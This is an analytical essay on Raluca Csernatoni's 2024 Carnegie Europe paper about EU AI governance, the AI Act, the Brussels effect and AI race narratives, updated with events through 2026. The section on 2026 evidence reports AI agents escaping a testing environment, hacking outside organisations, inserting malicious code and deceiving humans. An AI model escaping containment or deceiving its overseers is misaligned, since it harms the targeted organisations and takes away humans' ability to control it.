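# Raluca Csernatoni's "Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence"

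## The paper and the moment it was written

*Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Raluca Csernatoni, is a working paper on how the European Union regulates and funds artificial intelligence and how European leaders talk about it. Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published it on 6 March 2024. One week later the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law. Csernatoni is a fellow at Carnegie Europe who works on European security and defence and on emerging technologies. At the time she also led a team at EU Cyber Direct, a cyber diplomacy project.

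Csernatoni uses the term "technopolitics" for the way AI and political power, norms, money and narratives shape one another, and she makes three main claims under that heading. First, stories about AI as the key to state power, or as an unstoppable upheaval, influence what governments fund and regulate whether or not they are true, and they often suit the powerful actors who spread them. Second, parts of the AI Act may have real influence on markets abroad, but European rules alone will not become a comprehensive world standard. Third, the EU's investment and industry fall well short of its talk of technological sovereignty.

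The paper is a synthesis of existing sources, and Csernatoni reports no interviews, survey or dataset of her own. Her 83 endnotes cite Commission documents, press releases, news reports, think-tank papers and some political science. Four colleagues commented on drafts, which is a lighter check than a journal's peer review. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, supported the work. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the views are Csernatoni's alone.

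Much of the argument was more than four years old by then. In *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?*, a brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, Csernatoni (2019) asked whether the EU's first AI initiatives were "too little, and too late". The EU then had only voluntary ethics guidelines, and she warned that the attention to ethics might distract officials from writing enforceable law. She asked the "too little too late" question again in 2024, although the enforceable law was nearly finished by then. She also reused her 2019 description of the expert group that advised the Commission almost word for word.

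The other forerunner is *Europe and AI*, a Carnegie working paper in which Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova (2020) compared the AI strategies of seven European countries. They concluded that principles and regulation alone would not make the EU a global AI leader. They blamed a fragmented digital market, trouble attracting talent and outside investment, and weak commercial competitiveness. They also called the idea of an AI arms race too simplistic and thought that repeating it could make the competition worse, an early form of the 2024 claim about narratives. The main changes by 2024 are the weight Csernatoni gives to those narratives and the existence of a law to examine.

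### Technological sovereignty and strategic autonomy

Technological sovereignty is the EU's aim of controlling key technologies rather than depending on foreign suppliers. Ursula von der Leyen described this aim to the European Parliament in November 2019, days before she took office as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. She said Europe must have "mastery and ownership of key technologies", including quantum computing, AI, blockchain and critical chips.

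Strategic autonomy, the capacity to act alone when partners cannot or will not help, is an older and wider idea. EU leaders first announced it in 2013 for the defence industry and later extended it to defence and security in general, as Calderaro and Blumfelde recount in *Artificial intelligence and EU security* (2022). By July 2023 the governments of Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were also applying it to the economy. In a joint paper on "open strategic autonomy", they wanted the EU to be able to cope alone if necessary but cooperate where possible. Csernatoni treats the two aims as inseparable in AI because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes and because American companies dominate AI research and innovation in Europe.

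Csernatoni finds that the EU falls short of technological sovereignty, but she never defines the term. It could mean that European companies build the leading AI models themselves, or only that European buyers have enough alternatives that no single supplier can dictate terms, which is a much lower bar. Brattberg and colleagues had leaned towards the second meaning when they advised the EU to balance sovereignty against global supply chains. Other academics shared Csernatoni's pessimism. Calderaro and Blumfelde had already concluded that, without a leading AI industry or a coherent defence strategy, the EU had few tools beyond its capacity to regulate for leading on global AI standards.

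### The road to the vote

According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* (2025), the Commission had no new regulation in mind when it adopted an AI strategy in 2018 and appointed a group of experts to draft ethics guidelines. It decided to regulate because the experts pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. It also feared that member states would each write their own AI rules and break up the single market. The Commission published a blueprint for the law in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021.

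Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for, but a chatbot built on a large language model has many uses. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position within days of the launch, and the Parliament followed in June 2023. Their amendments treated generative AI quite differently, so the negotiators had to decide late in the process how to regulate a kind of model that the draft had not explicitly covered. They reached a political deal on 9 December 2023.

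France kept resisting after the deal. French officials argued that parts of the text could hold back domestic firms such as Mistral AI and LightOn, which hoped to compete with OpenAI and Google. According to Csernatoni, France wanted more protection for trade secrets, lighter high-risk obligations, and another look at the criteria for deciding which models pose "systemic risk". *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote* (Clark, 2024) also mentions doubts about France and Germany before the decisive meeting of national ambassadors in early February. After Germany and Italy dropped their reservations, France agreed to support the text, with conditions. Critics on the other side objected to last-minute changes that allowed police to run facial recognition on recorded footage without a judge's authorisation, since the Parliament had earlier called for a full ban on the technology.

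On 13 February two parliamentary committees approved the agreement by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The paper came out after this vote, when the politics were largely settled but the text was not yet law. Csernatoni expected the full Parliament to vote in April. It voted on 13 March, and the Council approved the Act on 21 May, according to the chronology at europeansources.info. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

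### What the AI Act requires

Smuha describes the AI Act as product safety legislation at heart. Toys and medical devices already had to meet certain requirements before anyone could sell them, and lawmakers extended this approach to software that can also harm people's rights. The duties grow with the risk, and most AI systems carry no new duties. The law covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

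The top tier of the 2024 law bans eight practices outright, among them social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans the police from using biometric data to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats or searches for victims. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists a ninth ban, added by a 2026 amendment and effective in December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

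High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy obligations. Some are part of products that already fall under safety law, such as cars and medical devices. Others are stand-alone software that mainly threatens people's rights, for example by sorting job applications, detecting cheating in exams or scoring creditworthiness. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also ensure accuracy and cybersecurity and register the system in an EU database. If providers follow technical standards from the EU's standards bodies, the authorities presume that they comply with the law. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

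Transparency duties cover other cases. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic images, audio, video and text must be marked as artificial.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the law, with two tiers. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them adversarially (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The law uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. Under the current text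 of *Article 51*, the European Commission can also place a model in that tier itself, and can change the threshold as technology develops. In its guidance on these models, the Commission puts the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions of euros and notes that only a handful of companies develop them.

Enforcement is divided the same way. National authorities supervise AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models with help from a panel of independent scientists. The maximum fines below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and, for general-purpose models, from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

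| Breach | Enforcer under the 2024 law | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High-risk and transparency duties | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |

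The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures in each row, except that national authorities can fine small and medium-sized companies only up to the lower one. The limit for a large technology company therefore grows with its revenue. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion for a banned practice.

### How far the paper can serve as a source

Several of Csernatoni's factual statements need correcting. She dates the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Biden White House, to October 2023. The correct date, October 2022, is in her endnote. She may have confused the Blueprint with President Biden's executive order on AI, which dates from October 2023 and which she mentions in the next sentence.

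She also describes the Bletchley Declaration, the outcome of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, as a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading AI companies. Company executives attended the summit, but only governments agreed to the declaration. Its official title, which she gives in full in her endnote, names only the "Countries Attending". The mistake matters in a paper about who gets to set the rules for AI because it credits companies with a commitment they did not make.

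Csernatoni puts the fine for supplying incorrect information at 1.5 percent of turnover, citing the Commission's announcement of the December 2023 deal. The text was still changing when she wrote, and Article 99 of the final law sets the fine at 1 percent, so anyone who uses her figure today will get the law wrong. Her account of the fundamental-rights assessments has a similar problem. She says they apply in sectors like insurance, healthcare and banking. Smuha explains that the final law places the duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private clinic that provides no public service would not have to carry out an assessment merely because it works in healthcare.

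Csernatoni's account of dates and institutions sometimes conflicts with her own references. She writes that the Act should enter into force by 2026, but seems to mean that most of its rules would apply from then. She describes the AI Office as awaiting approval by the Parliament and the Council, yet her endnote cites the Commission decision of January 2024 that established it, and her next paragraph treats the office as already existing. She cites an article dated 26 January for the ambassadors' meeting of 2 February. The article cannot have reported the outcome, although Clark's account confirms that the ambassadors approved the text. She also attributes some venture capital figures to a Commission report from the summer of 2022, while the endnote cites a McKinsey study from that September.

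None of these slips affects the three main claims. They occur where Csernatoni lists laws, summits and institutions, and the legal texts are a better source for those anyway. The paper is more useful as a statement of her argument and as a record of how a well-placed analyst in Brussels saw the AI Act just before its adoption. The evidence for her argument is uneven. The claims about regulation and industry rest on documents and figures that a reader can check. The claim about narratives needs evidence that a particular story changed a particular decision, which is harder to get, and she offers little of it beyond quotations from speeches and the work of other scholars.

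## Do stories about an AI race and AI catastrophe mislead policy?

Csernatoni argues that AI is not a neutral tool, because what engineers build depends on who pays them and what those people expect of the future. Governments, large companies and expert communities have far more say in this than anyone else. Her claim about narratives follows from this idea, which is the core of technopolitics. If a minister's picture of the future helps decide which projects get money and which laws get votes, it matters where the minister got that picture.

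### Power and disruption

In narratives of power, AI will decide which states rise and fall, so governments must win an arms race for it. Csernatoni thinks such stories also shape what the public accepts, and she finds them in Brussels too. In 2021, for example, Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, placed mastery of technology at the centre of a "new geopolitical order".

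Csernatoni's main military example is Ukraine, where Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Clearview AI and other companies have worked with the armed forces against Russia. The companies could test AI, drones and facial recognition in a real war, while Ukraine got immediate help and the prospect of a stronger technology sector afterwards. She concludes that technology companies now act independently and with outsize power in war, and that armies will probably hand some decisions to algorithms. The example supports her point about corporate power better than her point about stories, because Ukraine took the help in response to Russia's invasion and hardly needed a narrative about AI to persuade it.

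Narratives of disruption present AI as an unavoidable upheaval, whether it ends in abundance or ruin. The Commission defines a disruptive technology as one that brings radical rather than incremental change, and Csernatoni objects that this leaves open who is disrupting whom. She quotes the political scientist Charmaine Chua, who thinks the vagueness is no accident because it lets people pass off a crisis of capitalism as a technical problem for markets to solve.

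Csernatoni's example of the catastrophe story is von der Leyen's State of the Union address of September 2023. Von der Leyen quoted a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In the same speech she called AI powerful and adaptable for civilian and military uses, so Csernatoni says she tells both kinds of story.

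Csernatoni asks whom each story serves and what effects it has. She cites her Carnegie colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy, who warned that hype about superintelligence could draw attention and money away from more pressing problems and skew policy in favour of powerful interests. She gives few details, but examples are easy to think of. A company that warns that its next model might be catastrophically dangerous is also advertising how powerful the model will be, and large companies can afford to comply with strict rules that would put a small competitor out of business.

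Stories about AI can also be self-fulfilling. If enough officials believe in an arms race, they will spend more and move faster, their rivals will respond in kind, and a race will follow. Csernatoni thinks that race and catastrophe narratives both work this way, because they present one possible future as inevitable and leaders then stop looking for alternatives.

### How belief in a race could cause one

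Csernatoni is less concerned with who is ahead in AI than with governments and companies believing they are in a race. She argues that this belief alone may push them to cut corners on safety research and regulation. Fear that China will catch up may also turn Western governments against rules that would slow dangerous work, and make a global agreement harder to reach. She made the same argument more briefly in a commentary, *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI* (January 2024), where she feared that the damage to safety rules might be irreversible. She also points out that the United States and China are not purely rivals, since their research collaborations quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, although the pace has slowed since.

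She does not spell out the mechanism, but this example, which is not from her paper, shows what it requires. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or cut corners. The table gives one developer's result in points that combine profit, influence and safety.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a developer believes its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Being careful then earns 4*p* on average, and cutting corners earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice only if 4*p* is larger than 2 + *p*, so *p* has to be above two-thirds.

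A developer that sees a 70 percent chance of its rival staying careful expects 2.8 points from being careful and 2.7 from cutting corners, so it stays careful. At 60 percent, it expects 2.4 points from being careful and 2.6 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2 points when they could have had 4, and each can say it was right not to trust the other. Only their beliefs changed, as Csernatoni's argument requires. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

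If the lone corner-cutter's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever gets there first keeps the market or gains a lasting military lead, cutting corners earns 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* from taking care at any probability, so a developer does better by cutting corners even when it is certain that its rival will take care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and changing developers' beliefs about each other does not help. A penalty would help if someone could take 2 points from every developer that cuts corners. A lone corner-cutter would then get 3, two of them would get nothing, and taking care would never be the worse choice.

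Csernatoni and people who take the race at face value disagree largely about whether the true number is closer to 3 or to 5. Politicians who keep announcing a race do harm if it is 3, but if it is 5, they are describing the situation correctly, and criticizing them for it will not make anyone safer.

### The case for taking both stories seriously

There are good reasons to think the number is high. The United States and China have conflicting interests, and each would be worse off if the other had much better military AI. Csernatoni describes a "high-stakes rivalry" in which both governments have built AI into their defence strategies, and she mentions a Pentagon task force set up in August 2023 to study generative AI for military missions. A government that slows down alone risks the 0 in the table. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's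 Tech Ambitions* that US officials and some technology executives made this argument in September 2026, warning that a slowdown could give China an advantage.

Whether AI could cause a catastrophe, by contrast, is a factual question about what AI systems can do and whether people can control them. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they do not show that it is false.

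Csernatoni's question about interests also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that President Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax" and that his administration opposes international regulation because it might hold back innovation. Dismissing the danger also serves powerful actors, and a European campaign to debunk fears of extinction would have reinforced that message.

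The two narratives, which Csernatoni discusses together, can have opposite effects. A developer that believes a badly controlled model could ruin everyone, itself included, has less to gain from winning by cheating. Fear of catastrophe therefore lowers the payoff for cheating from 5 back towards 3, while fear of losing to China raises it. In 2026 the people who warned most loudly about loss of control tended to ask for a slowdown, and many who warned about China opposed one. A policymaker who tried to debunk both stories might weaken fear of catastrophe, the main restraint on the race.

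Csernatoni writes that it is imperative to debunk these narratives "whether they are true or false". But to debunk a claim is to show that it is false, which nobody can do to a true one. One could only talk people out of believing it, which would be a bad idea if the claim were a warning. Her mockery of "sci-fi-esque" superintelligence is also hard to reconcile with her conclusion, which is itself a quite alarming narrative of disruption. She warns there that rivals are rushing ahead with a technology "that is still not fully understood or controlled", without a matching effort to make it safe, and says that a détente may be crucial to humanity's long-term safety.

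The best reply for Csernatoni is that she means something milder by "debunk". She never says that the risk is zero. She calls the narratives "not entirely incorrect", and her first step for dealing with the extinction story is to collect more concrete evidence about it. Her deeper objection is to treating one future as inevitable. On this reading, she can consistently believe that uncontrolled AI is dangerous and that nobody has to rush to build it, and her call for a détente follows naturally. This seems the fairest way to read the paper, but it means giving up the idea that asking who benefits tells us much about how large the danger is.

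### The evidence of 2026

Some of the evidence Csernatoni asked for has since appeared. When she wrote about "hype", her example of the frontier was GPT-4, in which Microsoft researchers had seen "sparks" of general intelligence. In July 2026, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Policymakers cannot dismiss such capabilities as hype, whatever they think of the word "superintelligence".

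There were other such incidents. EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an October 2026 opinion piece by three analysts at the Center for the Study of Democracy, cites a Commission speech for a count of more than twenty loss-of-control incidents across the industry that year. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, spoke of agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans. At a Dublin summit in October, a co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). By then the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

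Loss of control was speculative before these incidents, but it has now happened on a small scale. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the odds of a catastrophe, since breaking into a company's servers is a long way from becoming impossible to stop. They also don't show that racing was to blame. Brussels has warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models out without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The OpenAI models, however, escaped while the company was testing them. Weak containment may still have been a way of cutting corners, but that claim would need evidence that haste caused it.

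There is more direct evidence that developers make their caution depend on their rivals. In July 2026 the AI Office met signatories of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with them. Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that under such a clause, a provider could consider deploying an unsafe model if competitors had started to do so.

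This is close to a written version of the assurance game, because the provider promises to be careful as long as the others are. The AI Office insisted that companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards. If Csernatoni is right about perceptions, the demand for evidence is important, because without it a company could lower its standards in response to a rumour about a competitor.

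### Attempts to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. The letter fits either version of the example. Developers might want this help because the race rests on mistrust and they would slow down if they could check on each other, but people caught in a prisoner's dilemma also want an outsider to change the payoffs. The letter is evidence against the idea that the race is inevitable, because the signers are inside the race and think governments could change its speed.

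Von der Leyen took up the phrase in her State of the Union address on 16 September, saying she planned to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*). She also said that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it itself, which Soares and Jahangir call a major shift from the year before. Three years after quoting the extinction statement, she still talked about the danger but no longer insisted that Europe had to win, so warning of catastrophe had not committed her to the idea of a race.

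Finland and Norway went further on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed, as did von der Leyen. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates are on the original list. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, are not.

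The proposed institution would help most in an assurance game, where verification lets each developer see that the others are careful, which raises *p* above two-thirds. If a developer that cuts corners alone stands to gain 5, inspectors are not enough and somebody has to impose penalties, which the call does not mention. Washington's resistance is a problem in either case. Uuk reports that Virkkunen nevertheless promised in the autumn to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, and argued that regulation builds the trust innovation depends on.

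Events in November gave supporters of an agreement some encouragement. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Democrats had also won both chambers of the US Congress, and the EU renewed its push for a global pact. Uuk notes von der Leyen's warning that working with Congress on the subject would take time. A large group of governments now supports the détente that Csernatoni called improbable in 2024, but a pledge to test and warn is still far from an agreement to slow down.

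### Europe's turn to defence technology

In *Europe Needs a Strategy for its Turn to New Defense Tech* (2026), a commentary Carnegie Europe published in June, Csernatoni writes that the EU is rapidly funding military technology without explaining what kind of war, power, autonomy and accountability it is meant to serve. The Commission speaks of a new paradigm of fast, cheap and adaptable innovation and cites lessons from Ukraine. Csernatoni accepts that Europe needs its flagship projects on drones, the eastern border, missiles and satellites, but she argues that together they do not form a theory of European defence.

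Csernatoni is particularly worried about the gap between civilian and military rules. The models that automate office work can also help with intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber defence, yet the EU protects fundamental rights in civilian uses while accelerating military innovation. The AI Act, Europe's main AI law, exempts systems that companies develop solely for military purposes, so it largely doesn't cover the literal arms race. Csernatoni wants the EU to move technology between the two fields without turning every start-up and laboratory into a defence asset. She also asks how people can keep exercising judgement once AI systems act at machine speed, a concern related to her earlier worry about algorithms in Ukraine.

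Some governments doubt that the EU needs another strategy, or think that choices about weapons belong to the member states and NATO. Csernatoni takes their scepticism as a further sign that Europe might buy disruptive technology before deciding what it wants to be. She has moved a little towards her opponents' position, since she now treats the threat as real and the build-up as necessary. "What is this for?" is also a more useful question for officials than "whom does this story serve?", because they can answer it in a budget or a strategy and others can hold them to the answer.

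### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence that a story had misled policy would be minutes or drafts showing that officials dropped a safety rule because they wrongly believed a rival was ahead. A company that invoked a marginal-risk clause in response to something a competitor had never done would also be almost ideal evidence for Csernatoni's argument.

If developers ever gain a reliable way to inspect each other, their behavior will make it clearer whether the race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, they will stay careful once they know that their rivals are careful, which would mean that mistrust was the main problem and Csernatoni was right about perceptions. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will cheat anyway because their interests really do conflict, and only penalties will restrain them.

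The argument about catastrophe depends on whether failures of control become more frequent and more serious as models become more capable. A raw count of incidents cannot show this, because companies may be running more agents and reporting more of what goes wrong. Researchers would need to know how often agents escape for a given amount of use, how much damage they do and how quickly anyone notices. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had and whether newer models are harder to monitor. If more capable models escaped control less often and were easier to monitor, Csernatoni's suspicion of the extinction story would look much more justified than it did at the end of 2026.

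## Can the EU set the world's rules for AI?

The European Commission says on its website that the AI Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Csernatoni agrees only in part. She expects the Act to influence some markets abroad but not to become a comprehensive world standard.

### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to shape rules and products worldwide by regulating its own market. The EU doesn't need a treaty to do this, because any company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow European rules. If making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, the company will sell the European version elsewhere too.

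Bradford names five conditions. The market must be so large that companies won't give it up, and the regulator needs the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because otherwise companies have nothing to change. They must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can move to a friendlier country. Finally, it must be impractical or expensive to make a separate version for Europe. Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility, and most of the argument about AI is about whether it holds.

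Scholars call it a *de facto* Brussels effect when companies voluntarily apply EU rules everywhere, and a *de jure* effect when other states write similar rules into their own law. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* one, since a company that already pays to comply with European rules may want its competitors at home to do the same. But a parliament can also copy an EU law that no company has voluntarily applied elsewhere, and companies can change their products without their governments passing similar laws.

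Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in an August 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law. They thought large US technology firms that sold high-risk systems were the most likely to change their products worldwide. The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added after ChatGPT appeared, now seems more likely to lead to such changes.

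### Which parts of the AI Act could spread

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that following EU rules outside Europe would cost the maker of a hiring tool €2 million a year in extra oversight and paperwork, while a separate European version would cost €200,000. The company will make two versions. The developer of a large general-purpose model will make only one, because a second training run costs at least tens of millions of euros and selling the safer European model everywhere may cost almost nothing extra. But if that model refused so many requests that the developer lost €200 million in sales outside Europe, a second version would be worth the money.

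The answer therefore differs from duty to duty, even within the same chapter of the law.

| Duty under the AI Act | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Respect copyright when choosing training data | Only by training a second model |
| Reduce dangerous capabilities during training | Only by training a second model |
| Protect a model from theft | Hardly, since thieves need only one copy |
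| Publish a summary of the training content | No, anyone can read it |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes |
| Provide human oversight and logs for a hiring tool | Yes |
| Tell users that a chatbot is a machine | Yes |

Researchers disagree about how much the first rows matter. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe both positions. One, which they take from Christoph, is that companies can vary their compliance by market more easily under AI rules than under data protection rules. Companies rebuilt their data systems for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company can offer the same model in every market but write full documentation for European customers and much less for everyone else. Christoph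 makes an exception for the most advanced models, where the EU might require changes to the model itself if it specifies them early enough.

Iradukunda disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Iradukunda therefore expects companies that sign the code to follow it everywhere, because customising a model for each market would be expensive. The two sides partly agree, since both expect the strongest effect at the frontier. However, Iradukunda's argument only covers signatories, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

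A company can also keep its products out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models there, and blamed unpredictable regulation. If many developers did this, Bradford's first condition would no longer hold. The European market is probably too valuable for most of them to abandon, but delaying a release by a few months costs much less than leaving for good, and developers can bargain by threatening a delay.

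### A crowd of other rule-makers

Csernatoni's main reason for doubt is that the EU is one rule-maker among many. She describes global AI governance as a regime complex, a set of overlapping agreements, bodies and norms with no single authority above them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and UNESCO both have AI principles. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers in October 2023, and governments meeting at Bletchley issued a declaration a month later. At the time, the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty, and a UN advisory body was preparing recommendations. More than sixty countries had national AI strategies by 2023, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI had published principles or safety commitments.

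The EU is also poorly organised for this kind of diplomacy. Its member states have different interests, and Csernatoni sees no common foreign policy on AI that could guide its dealings with Washington and Beijing. China had its own rules, including measures on generative AI in 2023, before the EU had finished its law.

China also poses a dilemma. Csernatoni expects any global approach that excludes it to achieve only marginal results. But if China takes part, disputes about democracy and human rights will enter the negotiations, and the agenda will shift towards Chinese views of governance. She doesn't propose a solution, and there may not be a good one. Governments could reduce the problem by negotiating on a narrow subject, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, where they need to agree on much less.

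Csernatoni distinguishes three options for regulating companies: no law beyond voluntary ethical principles, soft rules that hardly interfere with innovation and profit, and hard rules that restrict or forbid some uses. The industry prefers the first two. Her example is an accord against deceptive AI in elections, which twenty companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. She calls its principles generic and reactive, and criticizes it for not properly defining the harmful content. The AI Act combines all three approaches, since it bans some practices, regulates others and leaves most AI systems alone.

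Most of these reasons are about diplomacy, which the *de facto* Brussels effect doesn't depend on. A developer in San Francisco may apply an EU rule worldwide whether or not Paris and Berlin agree about China. The many voluntary principles don't prevent this either, because a company can follow both a binding law and a vague principle. Csernatoni's reasons are much better evidence against the prospect of a single world standard, which would require other governments to agree.

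The Council of Europe's treaty supports her on that point. She reported that the Commission was preparing to resist a US-led attempt to exempt private companies, although it wanted its own exemption for defence and national security. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets each party either apply its obligations to companies or address companies' activities through other measures. That is much less than the Commission wanted. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members, with none from Africa or South Asia.

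The complex has since grown. The UN now holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents it as a foundation for cooperation and a way to avoid a "race to the bottom". China has set up a rival forum in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which EUalive's contributors describe as offering the Global South AI governance on Chinese terms.

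### The law falls behind schedule

Csernatoni expected the AI Act to apply in full 24 months after its passage, with some exceptions. The European Parliament's research service now expects it to take full effect on 2 August 2028, four years after it entered into force.

The delay began with technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It points companies to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

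Delays in setting standards weaken both the law and the Brussels effect. A foreign company can build a specification into its products, and a foreign regulator can copy one. It is much harder to do either with a general instruction to manage risks or use good data.

Lawmakers responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. According to the regulation, late standards and slow preparations in the member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Parliament's research service says the law was adopted on 29 May 2026, but according to the Official Journal, which publishes the binding versions of EU laws, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The European Parliament recorded 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Official Journal published the law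 on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
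| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also changed the substance of the law. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to support it. A component that merely adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, so fewer systems will be high-risk. The Commission may also lift duties on products where sector-specific laws protect people equally well. But lawmakers also added a ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time.

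The delay damages the *de facto* effect less than its length suggests, because lawmakers postponed the rules that companies can most easily limit to Europe and left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The delay is worse for the *de jure* effect, because foreign parliaments would most naturally copy the high-risk chapter, and nobody can yet show them how well it works.

### The first use of the new powers

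The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which is a modest number given that some of these companies are among the richest in the world. The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation.

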